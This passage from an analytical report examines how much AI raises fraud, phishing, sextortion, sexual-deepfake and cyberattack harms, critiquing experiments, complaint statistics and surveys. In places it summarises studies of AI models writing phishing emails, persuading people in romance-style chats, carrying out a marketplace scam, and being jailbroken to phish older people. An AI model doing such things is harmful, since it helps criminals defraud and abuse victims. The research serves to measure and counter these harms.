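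| Better detection read as more crime | The detector's error rates, and results from running one version on both years' data |
| "AI-enabled" left undefined | Separate counts for synthetic voices, replayed recordings and other uses |
| Forecasts quoted as measurements | The starting figure, the growth rates and a scenario without AI |
| Big operations compared with small ones | Each operation's revenue before and after its first payment to an AI vendor |

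Even small error rates can distort counts of rare events. The share of calls in which Pindrop detected synthetic voices rose from about 0.12% to 0.33% during 2024. If its detector had wrongly flagged 0.1% of human callers throughout, the true share would have risen from about 0.02% to 0.23%, a much steeper increase than Pindrop reported. If instead an update had raised the false-alarm rate from zero to 0.2%, the true share would have barely changed. Both false-alarm rates are hypothetical, but a company could measure its own by running the detector on recordings of known origin and publish the result without naming customers.

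## Whether AI makes fraud more profitable: experiments, offenders' records and loss trends

Chainalysis found that scams with visible payments to AI vendors took 4.5 times as much money as others, but this figure mixes the effect of AI with the effect of being a large gang. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to receive a message written by AI or one written by a person, so that the offender's size and skill don't affect the comparison. But researchers can't take participants' money, so they measure an earlier step, usually a click on a link.

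### Phishing emails

Most of the experiments concern phishing, and several concern spear phishing, in which the sender tailors the message to a particular person. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities, who had signed up to receive targeted marketing. The researchers randomly split them into four groups. In the group that got an ordinary spam email, toned down until email programs stopped blocking it, 12% clicked. An email by human experts got clicks from 54% of its group, as did emails from an AI tool that first searched the web for information about each recipient. In the fourth group, where a person could correct the AI's work, 56% clicked. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate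 Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same rates.

The click rate for AI-written emails was about 4.5 times the rate for spam and about the same as the rate for expert-written emails. The percentages correspond to 14 clicks among 26 people for AI, 3 among 26 for spam and 13 among 24 for the experts. With so few people, both ratios are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 1.5 to 14 for AI against spam and 0.6 to 1.7 for AI against the experts. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person, so the comparison doesn't measure how AI would do against an expert who has the same information about the recipient.

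*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) made that comparison as part of phishing training for the 7,741 staff of a German university. A researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 personalised emails using the same public information as the AI, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
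|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, like the other three rates, it is 10.4%.)

The personalised AI emails got 2.4 times as many clicks as the generic human-written email but only 40% as many as the researcher's. When both emails were generic, AI made almost no difference.

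The study's headline result, that personalisation by AI nearly triples the click rate, is probably an overestimate. The AI could only personalise emails to people with public information online, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. People with public information click more often even when the email is generic. The researchers sent generic emails to about 600 of them, and averaging the published rates for this group gives about 6%, compared with less than 4% for people without any. Among people with public information, personalisation by AI raised clicks by a factor of about 1.8, though this estimate is rough because it relies on only about 600 generic emails.

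Other features of the experiment may have made the AI look less effective than it would be for a criminal. Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a private computer, because they assumed an attacker would want to avoid being noticed by an AI company. In a small trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles of the targets. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates.

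The AI's emails drew clicks less often than the researcher's, but the AI wrote them much faster. It needed about 45 seconds and three cents per email, while the researcher needed seven minutes. In an hour, on a single graphics processor, the AI could produce 80 emails and get about eight clicks. The researcher could produce eight or nine and get about two.

Earlier experiments fit the same pattern, in which AI usually beats a careless human writer and roughly equals or trails a careful one. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), with 112 participants, 30% to 44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 19% to 28% for ordinary phishing emails and 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a specialised method. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment with about 9,000 university employees, AI emails did about as well as human ones.

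Heiding and colleagues may be right that AI was catching up with human experts between 2023 and 2024, but the participants and the emails changed as well as the models. All of these experiments also used models much weaker than today's best, so AI's performance relative to a skilled human's could well be better now.

### Older people and long conversations

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each received up to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. The click rate per email was about 4.5%.

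The 11% doesn't show what AI added, because nobody in the study received an email written by a human. It also can't be compared with the 54% in the earlier experiment, because the emails and the recruitment were different. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them cautious. One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment. His click in that scam led to no loss, but an experiment that counts clicks would have recorded it as a success for the scammer.

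Romance scams depend on weeks of conversation, which a single email can't reproduce. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, 22 people texted two partners every day for a week, without knowing that one was an AI. Participants trusted the AI more and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. When the AI asked, 46% agreed (ten people), compared with 18% (four people) when the human asked.

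With so few people, the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than 2.5. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some participants may have preferred one app to the other. The experiment also compared the AI with beginners, since the human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues say that real scammers, who have months of practice, would probably do better.

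Insiders told the researchers in interviews that gangs hand victims over to senior specialists when it is time to take the money. So even a perfect version of this experiment would cover only the part of the scam in which the gang builds trust.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) comes closer to measuring money. It tests AI models as sellers in a marketplace scam that collects a delivery fee, and scores each conversation by what happened to the buyer's money. A model can seem to follow its instructions throughout and still not take the money, or recognise the harm and take the money anyway. Scoring only how persuasive the messages are would miss this. But the study measures whether a model carries out the scam, while R depends on how much more a criminal takes with the model than without it.

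| Experiment | Participants | AI compared with | Outcome | AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | Ordinary phishing | Click | 30–44% | 19–28% |
| | | Skilled humans | Click | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | Ordinary spam | Click | 54% | 12% |
| | | Skilled humans | Click | 54% | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | Nothing | Click | 11% | None |
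| Gressel and colleagues | 22 | Beginners | App installed | 46% | 18% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | Generic human email | Click | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| | | Skilled human | Click | 10.0% | 24.2% |

None of these experiments compares AI with the average working scammer, the comparison that matters most for R. A professional gang's emails are probably better than ordinary spam but worse than an expert's.

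### From clicks to money

R is a ratio of money taken, and a click rate is only the first part of what each email earns:

Loss per email = click rate × share of clickers who hand over details or money × average loss of those who do

If AI raises the click rate, the second factor may fall. The extra people who click may be more sceptical than those who would have clicked anyway, so more of them may stop at the next page. Even people who enter a password may lose nothing if their bank stops the payment.

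The number of attempts and the offender's capacity to deal with replies also matter. Suppose a scammer sends 10,000 generic emails a month, and 4% of recipients click. With AI he sends 30,000 personalised emails, and 10% click. The click rate rises by a factor of 2.5, but the number of clicks rises by a factor of 7.5, from 400 to 3,000. If he can turn each click into money as easily as before, R is 7.5. If he has to talk to each victim himself and 400 clicks already kept him fully occupied, R might be close to 1.

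Heiding and colleagues tried to estimate profit from their click rates. They found no credible data on how often a click on a phishing link earns the sender money, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, with a median of 2.35%. They took their figure of $136 earned per successful attack from industry estimates.

With the median rate, each AI email earns about $1.72 and each expert email about $1.73. After subtracting what the sender could earn in an average US job, AI emails still make a calculated profit of $66 per hour of work, while expert emails lose $31. The whole gap comes from the assumption that an AI email takes one minute of human work and an expert email takes 30.

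In the experiment, however, the experts wrote one email for about 25 people. Spreading the 30 minutes over all of them turns the loss of $31 into a profit of about $52 an hour, not far below the AI's $66. Heiding and colleagues argue that a single email would not suit a larger and more varied group. That is reasonable, but AI's advantage then depends on how many people one good human email would suit, which they didn't measure. They also counted 15 minutes of work for every copy of the spam email, although a spammer writes a message once and sends it to thousands.

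Their result is also sensitive to the borrowed conversion rate. They estimated that building an AI phishing tool takes $16,120 worth of a programmer's time. A scammer in a low-wage country would need to target 2,859 people to recover that cost at the highest conversion rate, and 54,123 at the lowest.

Profit also differs from uplift. In this calculation, the average loss per recipient is no higher for AI emails than for expert emails. Cheaper emails probably lead scammers to send more, which would raise losses, but these experiments don't measure that.

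### What offenders' records show

AI could help criminals by telling them things they don't know or by doing work they already know how to do, and the evidence for the second is much stronger. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gave 14 language models a series of requests about romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. About two thirds of the answers were refusals or no more useful than an ordinary web search, and 88.5% contained no usable material for an attack. Models whose safety training had been removed gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of their answers, compared with 5.6% across all the models.

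Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave relatively little uplift through information, at least without serious efforts to get around their safeguards. But the scam compounds have never lacked information, since they give new workers playbooks and weeks of training. They do need someone to hold thousands of conversations in good English, and a model can help with that while answering only requests that look innocent.

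The insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues described using ChatGPT for this kind of help. At least three quarters of the 34 people asked about AI also reported brief face-swapped video calls to reassure victims. Fewer than 35% had seen attempts at automation, such as software that lets one worker chat with several victims at once. An AI specialist at one syndicate said of language models, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing."

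That sentence describes two different effects, and the interviews don't show how large either one is. Gangs presumably find the tools worthwhile, but saving time alone would be reason enough to use them. The sample is also limited. Most interviewees were trafficking survivors whom the researchers reached through charities and survivor networks, so they had worked in compounds in Southeast Asia and had got out. Self-employed scammers elsewhere may use AI quite differently.

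Criminal forums, where offenders trade tools and advice, could show what people pay for AI and whether they buy it again. But sellers there have an incentive to exaggerate, and offenders who use ordinary chatbots don't need to buy special ones.

AI companies have a more direct record, because they can read what their users asked for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified each account's requests using a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Of these accounts, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malicious software, and only 6.5% had used it to move through a network they had already broken into. Phishing became slightly less common among them during the year.

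Verizon, the telecoms company, used a similar set of data in its 2026 report on data breaches. The data cover 793 offenders whom Anthropic identified between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Passwork, a software company. Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* reports that the offenders typically used AI for 15 techniques, and some for as many as 50. Verizon judged that AI was mainly helping criminals automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew how to detect, but warned that this assessment might soon be out of date.

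The number of techniques is a poor measure of harm, because a criminal could ask about 50 and never break into anything, or use AI for one and steal millions. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. But the score combines the offender's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and that better detection may explain part of the rise.

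These accounts are also a poor sample of criminals who use AI, because Anthropic had to notice them first, and Guru and colleagues then chose those with enough detail to classify. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot to write malicious software and 900 use it to write scam messages. If the company catches half of the first group and 1% of the second, its records will contain 50 malware writers and nine scammers. Scammers would then make up about 15% of the records, even though they are 90% of the offenders.

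The example is invented, but scam messages are hard to detect. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three widely used safety filters, which flagged none of them, probably because each message looked like ordinary friendly chat. Malicious software is much easier to recognise. Anthropic's dataset also covers only accounts that broke its rules on cyberattacks, so it probably leaves out scammers who used Claude only to write romantic messages. No company can see criminals who use a competitor's model, so Anthropic could not have seen the compound workers' use of AI, which was all on ChatGPT. Companies also can't see criminals who run a model on their own computers, as Czybik and colleagues did.

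The same caution applies to counts of criminal groups that companies have shut out. Heiding and Lermen mention that OpenAI has reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks. That number depends on how hard OpenAI looked as well as on how many networks there were. Even a complete list of offenders would not include how much they stole, which the AI company normally cannot know. Police and banks may know the losses but not whether the criminals used AI. Mai and colleagues found that incident reports rarely specify which model the criminals used.

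### The rise in losses since 2020

If AI makes fraud much more profitable, total losses should eventually rise. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that an FTC official told Congress in March 2026 that losses reported to the agency's Consumer Sentinel database had risen by nearly 430% since 2020. Reported losses were $15.9 billion in 2025, which implies about $3 billion in 2020.

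Reported losses were already rising quickly before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. They grew by well over 50% a year between 2020 and 2022, and growth then slowed to about 22% a year over the next three years. The FTC put reported losses for 2022 at about $8.8 billion, so a little under half of the increase since 2020 had happened by the end of that year.

AI may still have had an effect. Whatever drove the earlier rise may have faded just as AI began to add to losses, and without AI the growth might have slowed even more. But it is hard to attribute the whole 430% increase to AI, because so much of it came earlier.

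According to the FTC official, the rise came largely from a sharp increase in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Losses reported by people aged 60 and over also rose, from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, and the FTC attributes most of that increase to large losses from investment, romance and impersonation scams. AI could plausibly help scammers with all three, since they involve long conversations or pretending to be someone else. However, these scams would also benefit most from several other changes.

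Cryptocurrency lets a victim send a large sum abroad in minutes, and nobody can reverse the payment. Banks have also made ordinary transfers faster, which leaves less time to stop them. Bank payments accounted for more of the reported losses in 2025 than any other payment method. Criminal syndicates built scam compounds with thousands of workers, and Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Scammers also found more victims on social media, the contact method with the highest reported losses.

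Some of the rise may not be fraud at all. Grosz and Raval's finding that a better website raised complaints to the FTC by 28% matters here because of the date. The FTC opened its current complaint website in October 2020, so for most of the year from which the 430% is measured, people were still using the old one. If the new site raised reported losses by the same 28%, the true increase would be about 310%:

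5.3 ÷ 1.28 = 4.1

The correction to dollar losses is probably smaller than the correction to complaint counts. Someone who lost $200,000 will fill in even a bad form, so many of the extra complaints may have come from people with small losses. US consumer prices also rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so the same fraud looks larger in dollars. Even if both corrections are applied in full, losses would still have more than tripled, so better reporting and inflation can't explain most of the rise.

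Changes in reporting could distort shorter comparisons more seriously. Reported losses rose by between a quarter and a third from 2024 to 2025, depending on which 2024 figure is used. A change in reporting as large as the one Grosz and Raval measured could produce most or all of that rise even if fraud had not increased. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a trend is reliable only while such biases stay the same.

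The possible causes would leave different traces in the data.

| Possible cause | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | Losses rise mainly among victims who pay with it |
| Faster bank payments | Losses rise when a country or bank introduces them, and banks recover less |
| Scam compounds | Investment and romance losses rise as compounds expand, and fall after large raids |
| Easier reporting | Complaints rise, but the number of victims in surveys doesn't |
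| AI | Losses rise most where scammers previously lacked the language, voices or staff |

Several of these causes can operate at once and strengthen each other. A compound that uses ChatGPT to talk to a victim in Portuguese still needs workers to paste in the messages and a cryptocurrency account to receive the money.

### Comparisons that could isolate AI's effect

Economists often study causes they can't control by finding two groups that were similar until something changed for only one of them. They compare how much each group changed. For fraud, the first group would be people or scams that AI affected strongly, and the second would be people or scams that it hardly affected:

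R ≈ growth of losses in the affected group ÷ growth of losses in the comparison group

Grosz and Raval's study of the complaint website shows that researchers can use a sudden change to learn about fraud data, but the study concerned reporting rather than AI. No one appears to have published a similar comparison for AI's effect on fraud losses.

Few scammers speak Finnish, and before language models, machine-translated messages in Finnish were often easy to recognise. If AI removed that protection, losses should have risen faster among Finnish speakers than among people whom scammers could already address fluently. Finland's Swedish speakers could serve as a comparison group because they use the same banks and report to the same police.

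Suppose losses among Finnish speakers rise from €10 million to €18 million, while losses among Swedish speakers rise by a factor of 1.3, from €2 million to €2.6 million. If losses among Finnish speakers would also have grown by a factor of 1.3 without AI, they would have reached €13 million, so AI caused €5 million of the losses and R is about 1.4. Here R applies to all losses among Finnish speakers, whether or not anyone can tell that a particular scam involved AI, which is a great advantage over methods that rely on victims to recognise it.

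The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have grown equally, which researchers could check by comparing their growth over several years before ChatGPT. It would be too low if AI also helped scammers in Swedish, because the comparison would then measure only the difference between AI's effects on the two groups. It would overstate total uplift if gangs moved workers from one language to the other. Insiders say ChatGPT let the compounds work in larger languages, such as Arabic and Spanish. These would provide more data, but gangs could already have had many workers who spoke them.

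Researchers could compare scams that depend on conversation with frauds that gain little from AI, such as stealing cheques from the post. Existing figures allow a rough version of this comparison. Business email compromise depends on a convincing message, but the losses from it reported to the FBI rose by only about 11% between 2022 and 2025, while total losses reported to the FTC rose by about 80%.

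That is evidence against a very large effect of AI on this type of fraud, but not against a moderate one. Losses might have fallen without AI, because companies may have improved their payment checks. Investment scams have the opposite problem, because cryptocurrency and scam compounds would have increased them anyway. A better test would keep the scam type and payment method the same, and compare scams that rely on long conversations with those that don't.

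**Losing access to a tool.** When a chatbot fails for a day or its developer bans a gang's accounts, researchers could check whether the gang's income drops. For a ban, they would need to combine the developer's record of the date with data on payments into the gang's cryptocurrency wallets, which a company such as Chainalysis may be able to see.

An outage of a few hours might show up quickly in the number of phishing emails, but its effect on romance scams would be hard to find, because a victim who would have been won over that day might not have paid for another month. Bans last longer, but gangs can open new accounts or switch to another model. Thirty of the 34 recent interviewees in the compounds already reached ChatGPT through software that hides a user's location, so blocking it in one country would probably achieve little. If a gang's income recovered within a week of a ban, the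 developer would learn how much its own ban had achieved, but much less about what would happen if nobody had AI.

**Scam gangs' own records.** The most useful records may be inside scam compounds, where managers set strict quotas and have good reason to track each team's income. If police seized these records from a gang that gave ChatGPT to some teams before others, researchers could compare the teams' income before and after. This would measure money rather than clicks, and everyone compared would be a working scammer. Researchers would still have to ask why some teams got ChatGPT first, since a manager might well have started with the best ones.

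## Sexual imagery, extortion and cyberattacks: the same problem with different records

Fraud losses can be measured in dollars. For other harms, analysts have to decide what to count before they can estimate the total, the share that involves AI and the part that AI caused. For sexual deepfakes (realistic fake nudes or sexual images of real people), they could count images, people depicted or people threatened. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. The page lists just over 275 identified direct victims for 2024 and 2025. One child can appear in many files, some files may not show a real person, and investigators presumably never identify many of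 the real children shown.

If the unit is people depicted, the formula becomes:

AI-caused victims = V × (1 − 1/R)

V is the number of people depicted in AI-made sexual images, and R is the factor by which AI multiplied the number of victims those offenders had. Nobody has measured R, but it may be large. Without AI, someone who wanted a nude of a classmate needed a real one or some skill at photo editing, while a "nudify" app needs only an ordinary photo. If R is 5, AI caused 80% of the cases, and if R is 20, it caused 95%. At values this high, errors in R matter little, so V is probably the larger source of uncertainty.

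### Surveys of victims

Mengesha and colleagues recommend prevalence surveys for sexual deepfakes, which they consider common enough for a survey to detect, but few such surveys exist. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the research, finds that many surveys put deepfakes in the same category as other image-based abuse, so nobody can separate the two afterwards.

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports the largest recent survey of adults, which covered more than 16,000 people in ten countries in mid-2023. In the survey, 22.6% said that someone had made, taken or shared intimate images of them without consent, or had threatened to share such images. Of these victims, 30.9% had told nobody. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 1.2% of respondents said that someone had made a sexual deepfake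 of them. If the two figures applied to the same population, deepfakes would have affected about one victim in 20. Image tools have improved a great deal since 2023, so the share is probably higher now.

Surveys of young people are newer, and their results differ widely. Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, asked US teenagers for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you". Four percent said yes. The figure in Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) was 6%. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports 36.3%. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) gives a rate of one in 25 for a single year in the worst-affected of 11 countries. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* cites a Spanish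 study in which one in five young people said someone had made deepfake nudes of them before they turned 18.

| Survey | Sample | Period | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, late 2025 | 657 US teens aged 13–17 | Ever | 4% |
| Thorn, 2024 | Teens in a sample of 1,200 people aged 13–20 | Ever | 6% |
| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet users aged 12–17 in each of 11 countries | Past year | Up to 4% |
| Steel, January 2025 | 557 US teens aged 13–17 | Ever | 36% |

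Steel's rate is about nine times Thorn's, although both surveys used online panels of US teenagers and required a parent's consent. An increase over time can't explain the gap, because Steel's survey came first. Parents who saw Steel's questions may have been more likely to consent if their child had been a victim, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Of 9,098 parents, 967 consented. If the true rate was 4%, about 96% of victims' parents would have had to consent to produce Steel's rate, compared with 7% of other parents, and many victims' parents would not have known that their child was a victim.

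Careless or invented answers seem a more likely explanation. Steel excluded 264 of the 936 young people who agreed to take part because they were outside the age range. Of the rest, 55% said they had used a nudify tool to make an image of themselves, which is hard to believe. The answer options, such as "I have never done this", also suit questions about the respondent's own behaviour better than questions about being a victim. Steel calls the victim figures a lower bound because the survey left out images made by adults, but false answers could easily inflate the figures by more than that omission reduces them.

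Thorn's 4% is more plausible, though it comes from only about 26 teenagers. The drop from 6% is weak evidence of improvement. A teenager who had been a victim by 2024 still counted as one in 2025, so the true rate could fall only as older teens left the age group and younger ones joined it. The question also offered no "not sure" option. When Thorn asked teenagers whether they had seen a deepfake nude of another young person, 13% were unsure, nearly twice the share who said yes.

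UNICEF's household surveys are the best of these, because they did not rely on people who had signed up to answer questionnaires. However, UNICEF states that at least 1.2 million children "disclosed" such images, but its researchers interviewed only about 11,000. The 1.2 million is a projection to the whole population. If no country's rate was above 4%, at most about 440 of the children interviewed disclosed anything.

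None of these surveys can count people who don't know that an image of them exists. A classmate can make a fake nude, show it to friends and delete it without the person in it finding out.

### Extortion and the missing question

In sexual extortion, or sextortion, an offender threatens to share a sexual image unless the victim meets a demand. In Thorn's survey, 4% of minors aged 9 to 17 had experienced it. Of those victims, 16% said the offender wanted money and 36% said the offender wanted more sexual images. The 16% and 36% figures are rough because they come from about 40 children, but they suggest that measuring only financial losses would miss most of the harm.

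Thorn's question covered any image, "real or fake", so we can't tell from the answers what AI added. NCMEC describes cases in which a child refused to send a nude and the offender made one with AI instead. Without AI, the offenders probably could not have made those threats, or at least not as easily. AI may add little when the offender already has a real image.

A survey could separate these cases by also asking anyone threatened in the past year whether the image was real or fake, whether the offender also had a real one, and whether the offender had first asked for one and been refused. Suppose 300 of 10,000 teenagers were threatened, 100 of them with a fake, and in 70 of those 100 cases the offender had no real image. The other 30 could have been threatened anyway. Perhaps 20 of the 70 offenders without a real image would, without AI, have obtained one from the same child or another.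 That would make 50 victims instead of 100, so R is 2 and AI caused 50 cases.

The victims can supply every number in that example except the 20. To estimate it, researchers would need to know whether threats of all kinds are increasing or fakes are replacing real images. The evidence conflicts. In Thorn's surveys, the share of minors who had ever been sexually extorted fell from 6% in 2023 to 4% in 2025, though the question's wording changed slightly. But NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) puts reports of online enticement, which include sextortion, at 1.4 million in 2025, up 156% from 2024.

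Reports can rise for other reasons. Online platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes this to a law that widened the duty to report.

### Counting images where people make them

Researchers can also look for fake images where they are made, without asking the people depicted. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined public conversations on the social network X in which users asked its chatbot, Grok, for images. Software flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations, and human reviewers judged that Grok had probably made a non-consensual intimate image in 1,526 of those, or 3.05% of all the conversations. In 57 of the 1,526, the users said they were the person depicted, so they may have consented.

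This count includes images that the person depicted never saw. It could still be too low, because the reviewers looked for errors only among the flagged conversations. If the software had missed a case in 1% of the unflagged conversations, the total would rise by almost a third. The study also does not cover private apps, where people who want to hide what they are doing would presumably go.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) measured the supply of tools. It found almost 35,000 downloadable AI models built to imitate particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. Downloads measure exposure rather than harm, since one user may make thousands of images and another may make none.

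The people these models imitate also differ from the victims in surveys. Of more than 2,000 models that *Deepfakes on Demand* analysed in detail, 96% targeted women. But in Thorn's survey, 5% of boys and 2% of girls said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Men also reported a higher rate than women in the earlier study that Umbach and colleagues cite. Many of the models depict celebrities, who are too few to affect a survey. Women may also be less likely than men to know that the images exist, in which case surveys would miss a larger share of female victims than of male victims.

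### A million reports from one company's scans

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the last increase came from one company, so it doesn't show that offending rose as sharply.

| Type of report in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or engaging with an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
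| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and asking AI to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data, from other reports | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

(The rounded categories add up to about 70,000 less than the total.)

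Amazon scanned billions of files from the public web before training its AI models on them, and its system automatically reported possible abuse material. After human review, Amazon found that 99.6% of these 1,098,047 reports were false positives and retracted them, leaving 4,376. The false positives had added more than a million reports to the count, although none came from a victim or involved an offender using AI.

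The CyberTipline's form contributed to the confusion. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for anything from an AI-made image to an old photograph in training data. In the first half of 2025, Amazon submitted 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked. The New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-made images, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article.

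Pfefferkorn goes too far in concluding that there never was a massive increase in AI-made abuse material. Without Amazon, there were still between 330,000 and 400,000 reports in 2025. That is between five and eleven times as many as in 2024, depending on how many of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed that year had the box ticked. Part of that rise could also come from more companies looking for such material or ticking the box.

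The box also misses most AI-generated files. NCMEC's staff labelled 158,000 files as AI-generated over three years, while companies flagged just over 11,000. Even if every flag was correct, the companies identified only about 7% as many files as the staff did. Their labels therefore have low sensitivity, in the sense used for AI labels on fraud complaints, and Amazon's reports show that a tag can also produce many false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it is working on more detailed reporting, but that companies will still decide what to include.

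### Breaches at financial firms

Companies that suffer a cyberattack have staff who investigate it, and the law requires many of them to disclose breaches, so one might expect better data on cyberattacks than on sexual images. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled attacks were causing more data breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. They used Verizon's annual collections of security incidents, each covering a year ending in October.

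| Confirmed breaches in finance and insurance | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 117 | 50 |
| Firms of unknown size | 648 | 892 |
| Whole sector | 927 | 1,300 |

Breaches known to be at large firms fell by 57%, while those in the whole sector rose by 40%. But Verizon doesn't know the size of the firm in about 70% of cases. Assuming large firms made up the same share of these cases in both years, their total breaches fell if that share was below about 27% and rose if it was higher.

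The known cases are also unrepresentative. Among large firms, 87% of recorded incidents in the first year and 96% in the second were breaches, compared with about 28% and 34% for the whole sector. Mengesha and colleagues think disclosure laws push large firms to investigate possible breaches thoroughly, while the firms deal with other incidents internally and tell nobody outside. A difference in how well firms stop attacks once they start probably doesn't explain a gap this large. The organisations that give Verizon data also change from year to year, so the researchers treat the fall from 117 to 50 as noise.

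No source records which breaches involved AI, so Mengesha and colleagues assume that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the financial sector now do. This puts the AI-involved share close to 100% but doesn't measure how many breaches AI caused. They also lack a count of attempted attacks. They could estimate the number of large financial firms worldwide (1,500 to 2,500), but that number would hardly change if each firm faced ten times as many attacks. Because neither trend was clear, they declined to classify the question.

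They suggest that the authorities who receive breach disclosures may have enough data to do better. Those authorities would know the size of each firm, but they would also need reports of failed attacks to measure exposure. Estimates for smaller firms would remain a problem, as in the Dutch ransomware study, where they varied most.

### Whether researchers studied the wrong deepfakes

Gaps in the records also matter for deciding which harms to work on. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, published in May 2026, Raza argues that researchers prepared for fake videos of politicians and other public figures, while the harm came mainly from intimate imagery and voice scams. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a particular threat, 276 concerned video of public figures, 111 concerned audio and one concerned intimate imagery made by peers. The search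 covered few papers from conferences on security or human-computer interaction, as Raza acknowledges, so researchers may have studied such imagery more than these counts show.

To assess harm, Raza combines complaint data, incident databases, victim surveys and well-known cases. In 2024, fake nudes affected more than 500 South Korean schools and thousands of victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child sexual abuse material, assessed 13 AI-made videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. By contrast, Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a major election in 2024.

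Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The rise in videos is measured from a base of only 13 and may partly depend on where analysts searched. Raza also says FBI complaints about synthetic media grew more than tenfold, but the FBI's first count of complaints that mention AI covers only 2025.

Raza argues that unreported cases would only strengthen the conclusion, because private images and voice scams go unrecorded more often than political videos. This is probably right for the number of fake images and videos. A fake nude may never leave a group chat, whereas a political video has to reach many people to have much effect. Journalists also look for political videos and favour political stories, so databases built from news coverage should overstate the share of political cases.

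The harm from political video is harder to see, however. Someone who believes a fake video of a candidate has lost no money, has nobody to complain to, and may never learn that it was fake. Raza also sets a much higher bar for political harm, counting a video only if it changed who won, whereas a single teenager in a fake nude counts as a victim. A video that moved 50,000 votes in an election decided by 500,000 would not count as harmful under Raza's test.

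Figures for AI voice scams miss unreported cases, and they are also unreliable because people often mistake human voices for AI. The evidence on intimate imagery is firmer, because surveys find victims who never complained to anyone. Far more people are probably victims of fake intimate images than appear in fake political videos, and one detection paper is very little for a problem of that size. Researchers don't yet know whether political videos do less harm overall. To find out, they would have to show voters the fake videos that circulated before an election and ask which ones they had seen, whether they had believed them and whether the videos had affected their vote.
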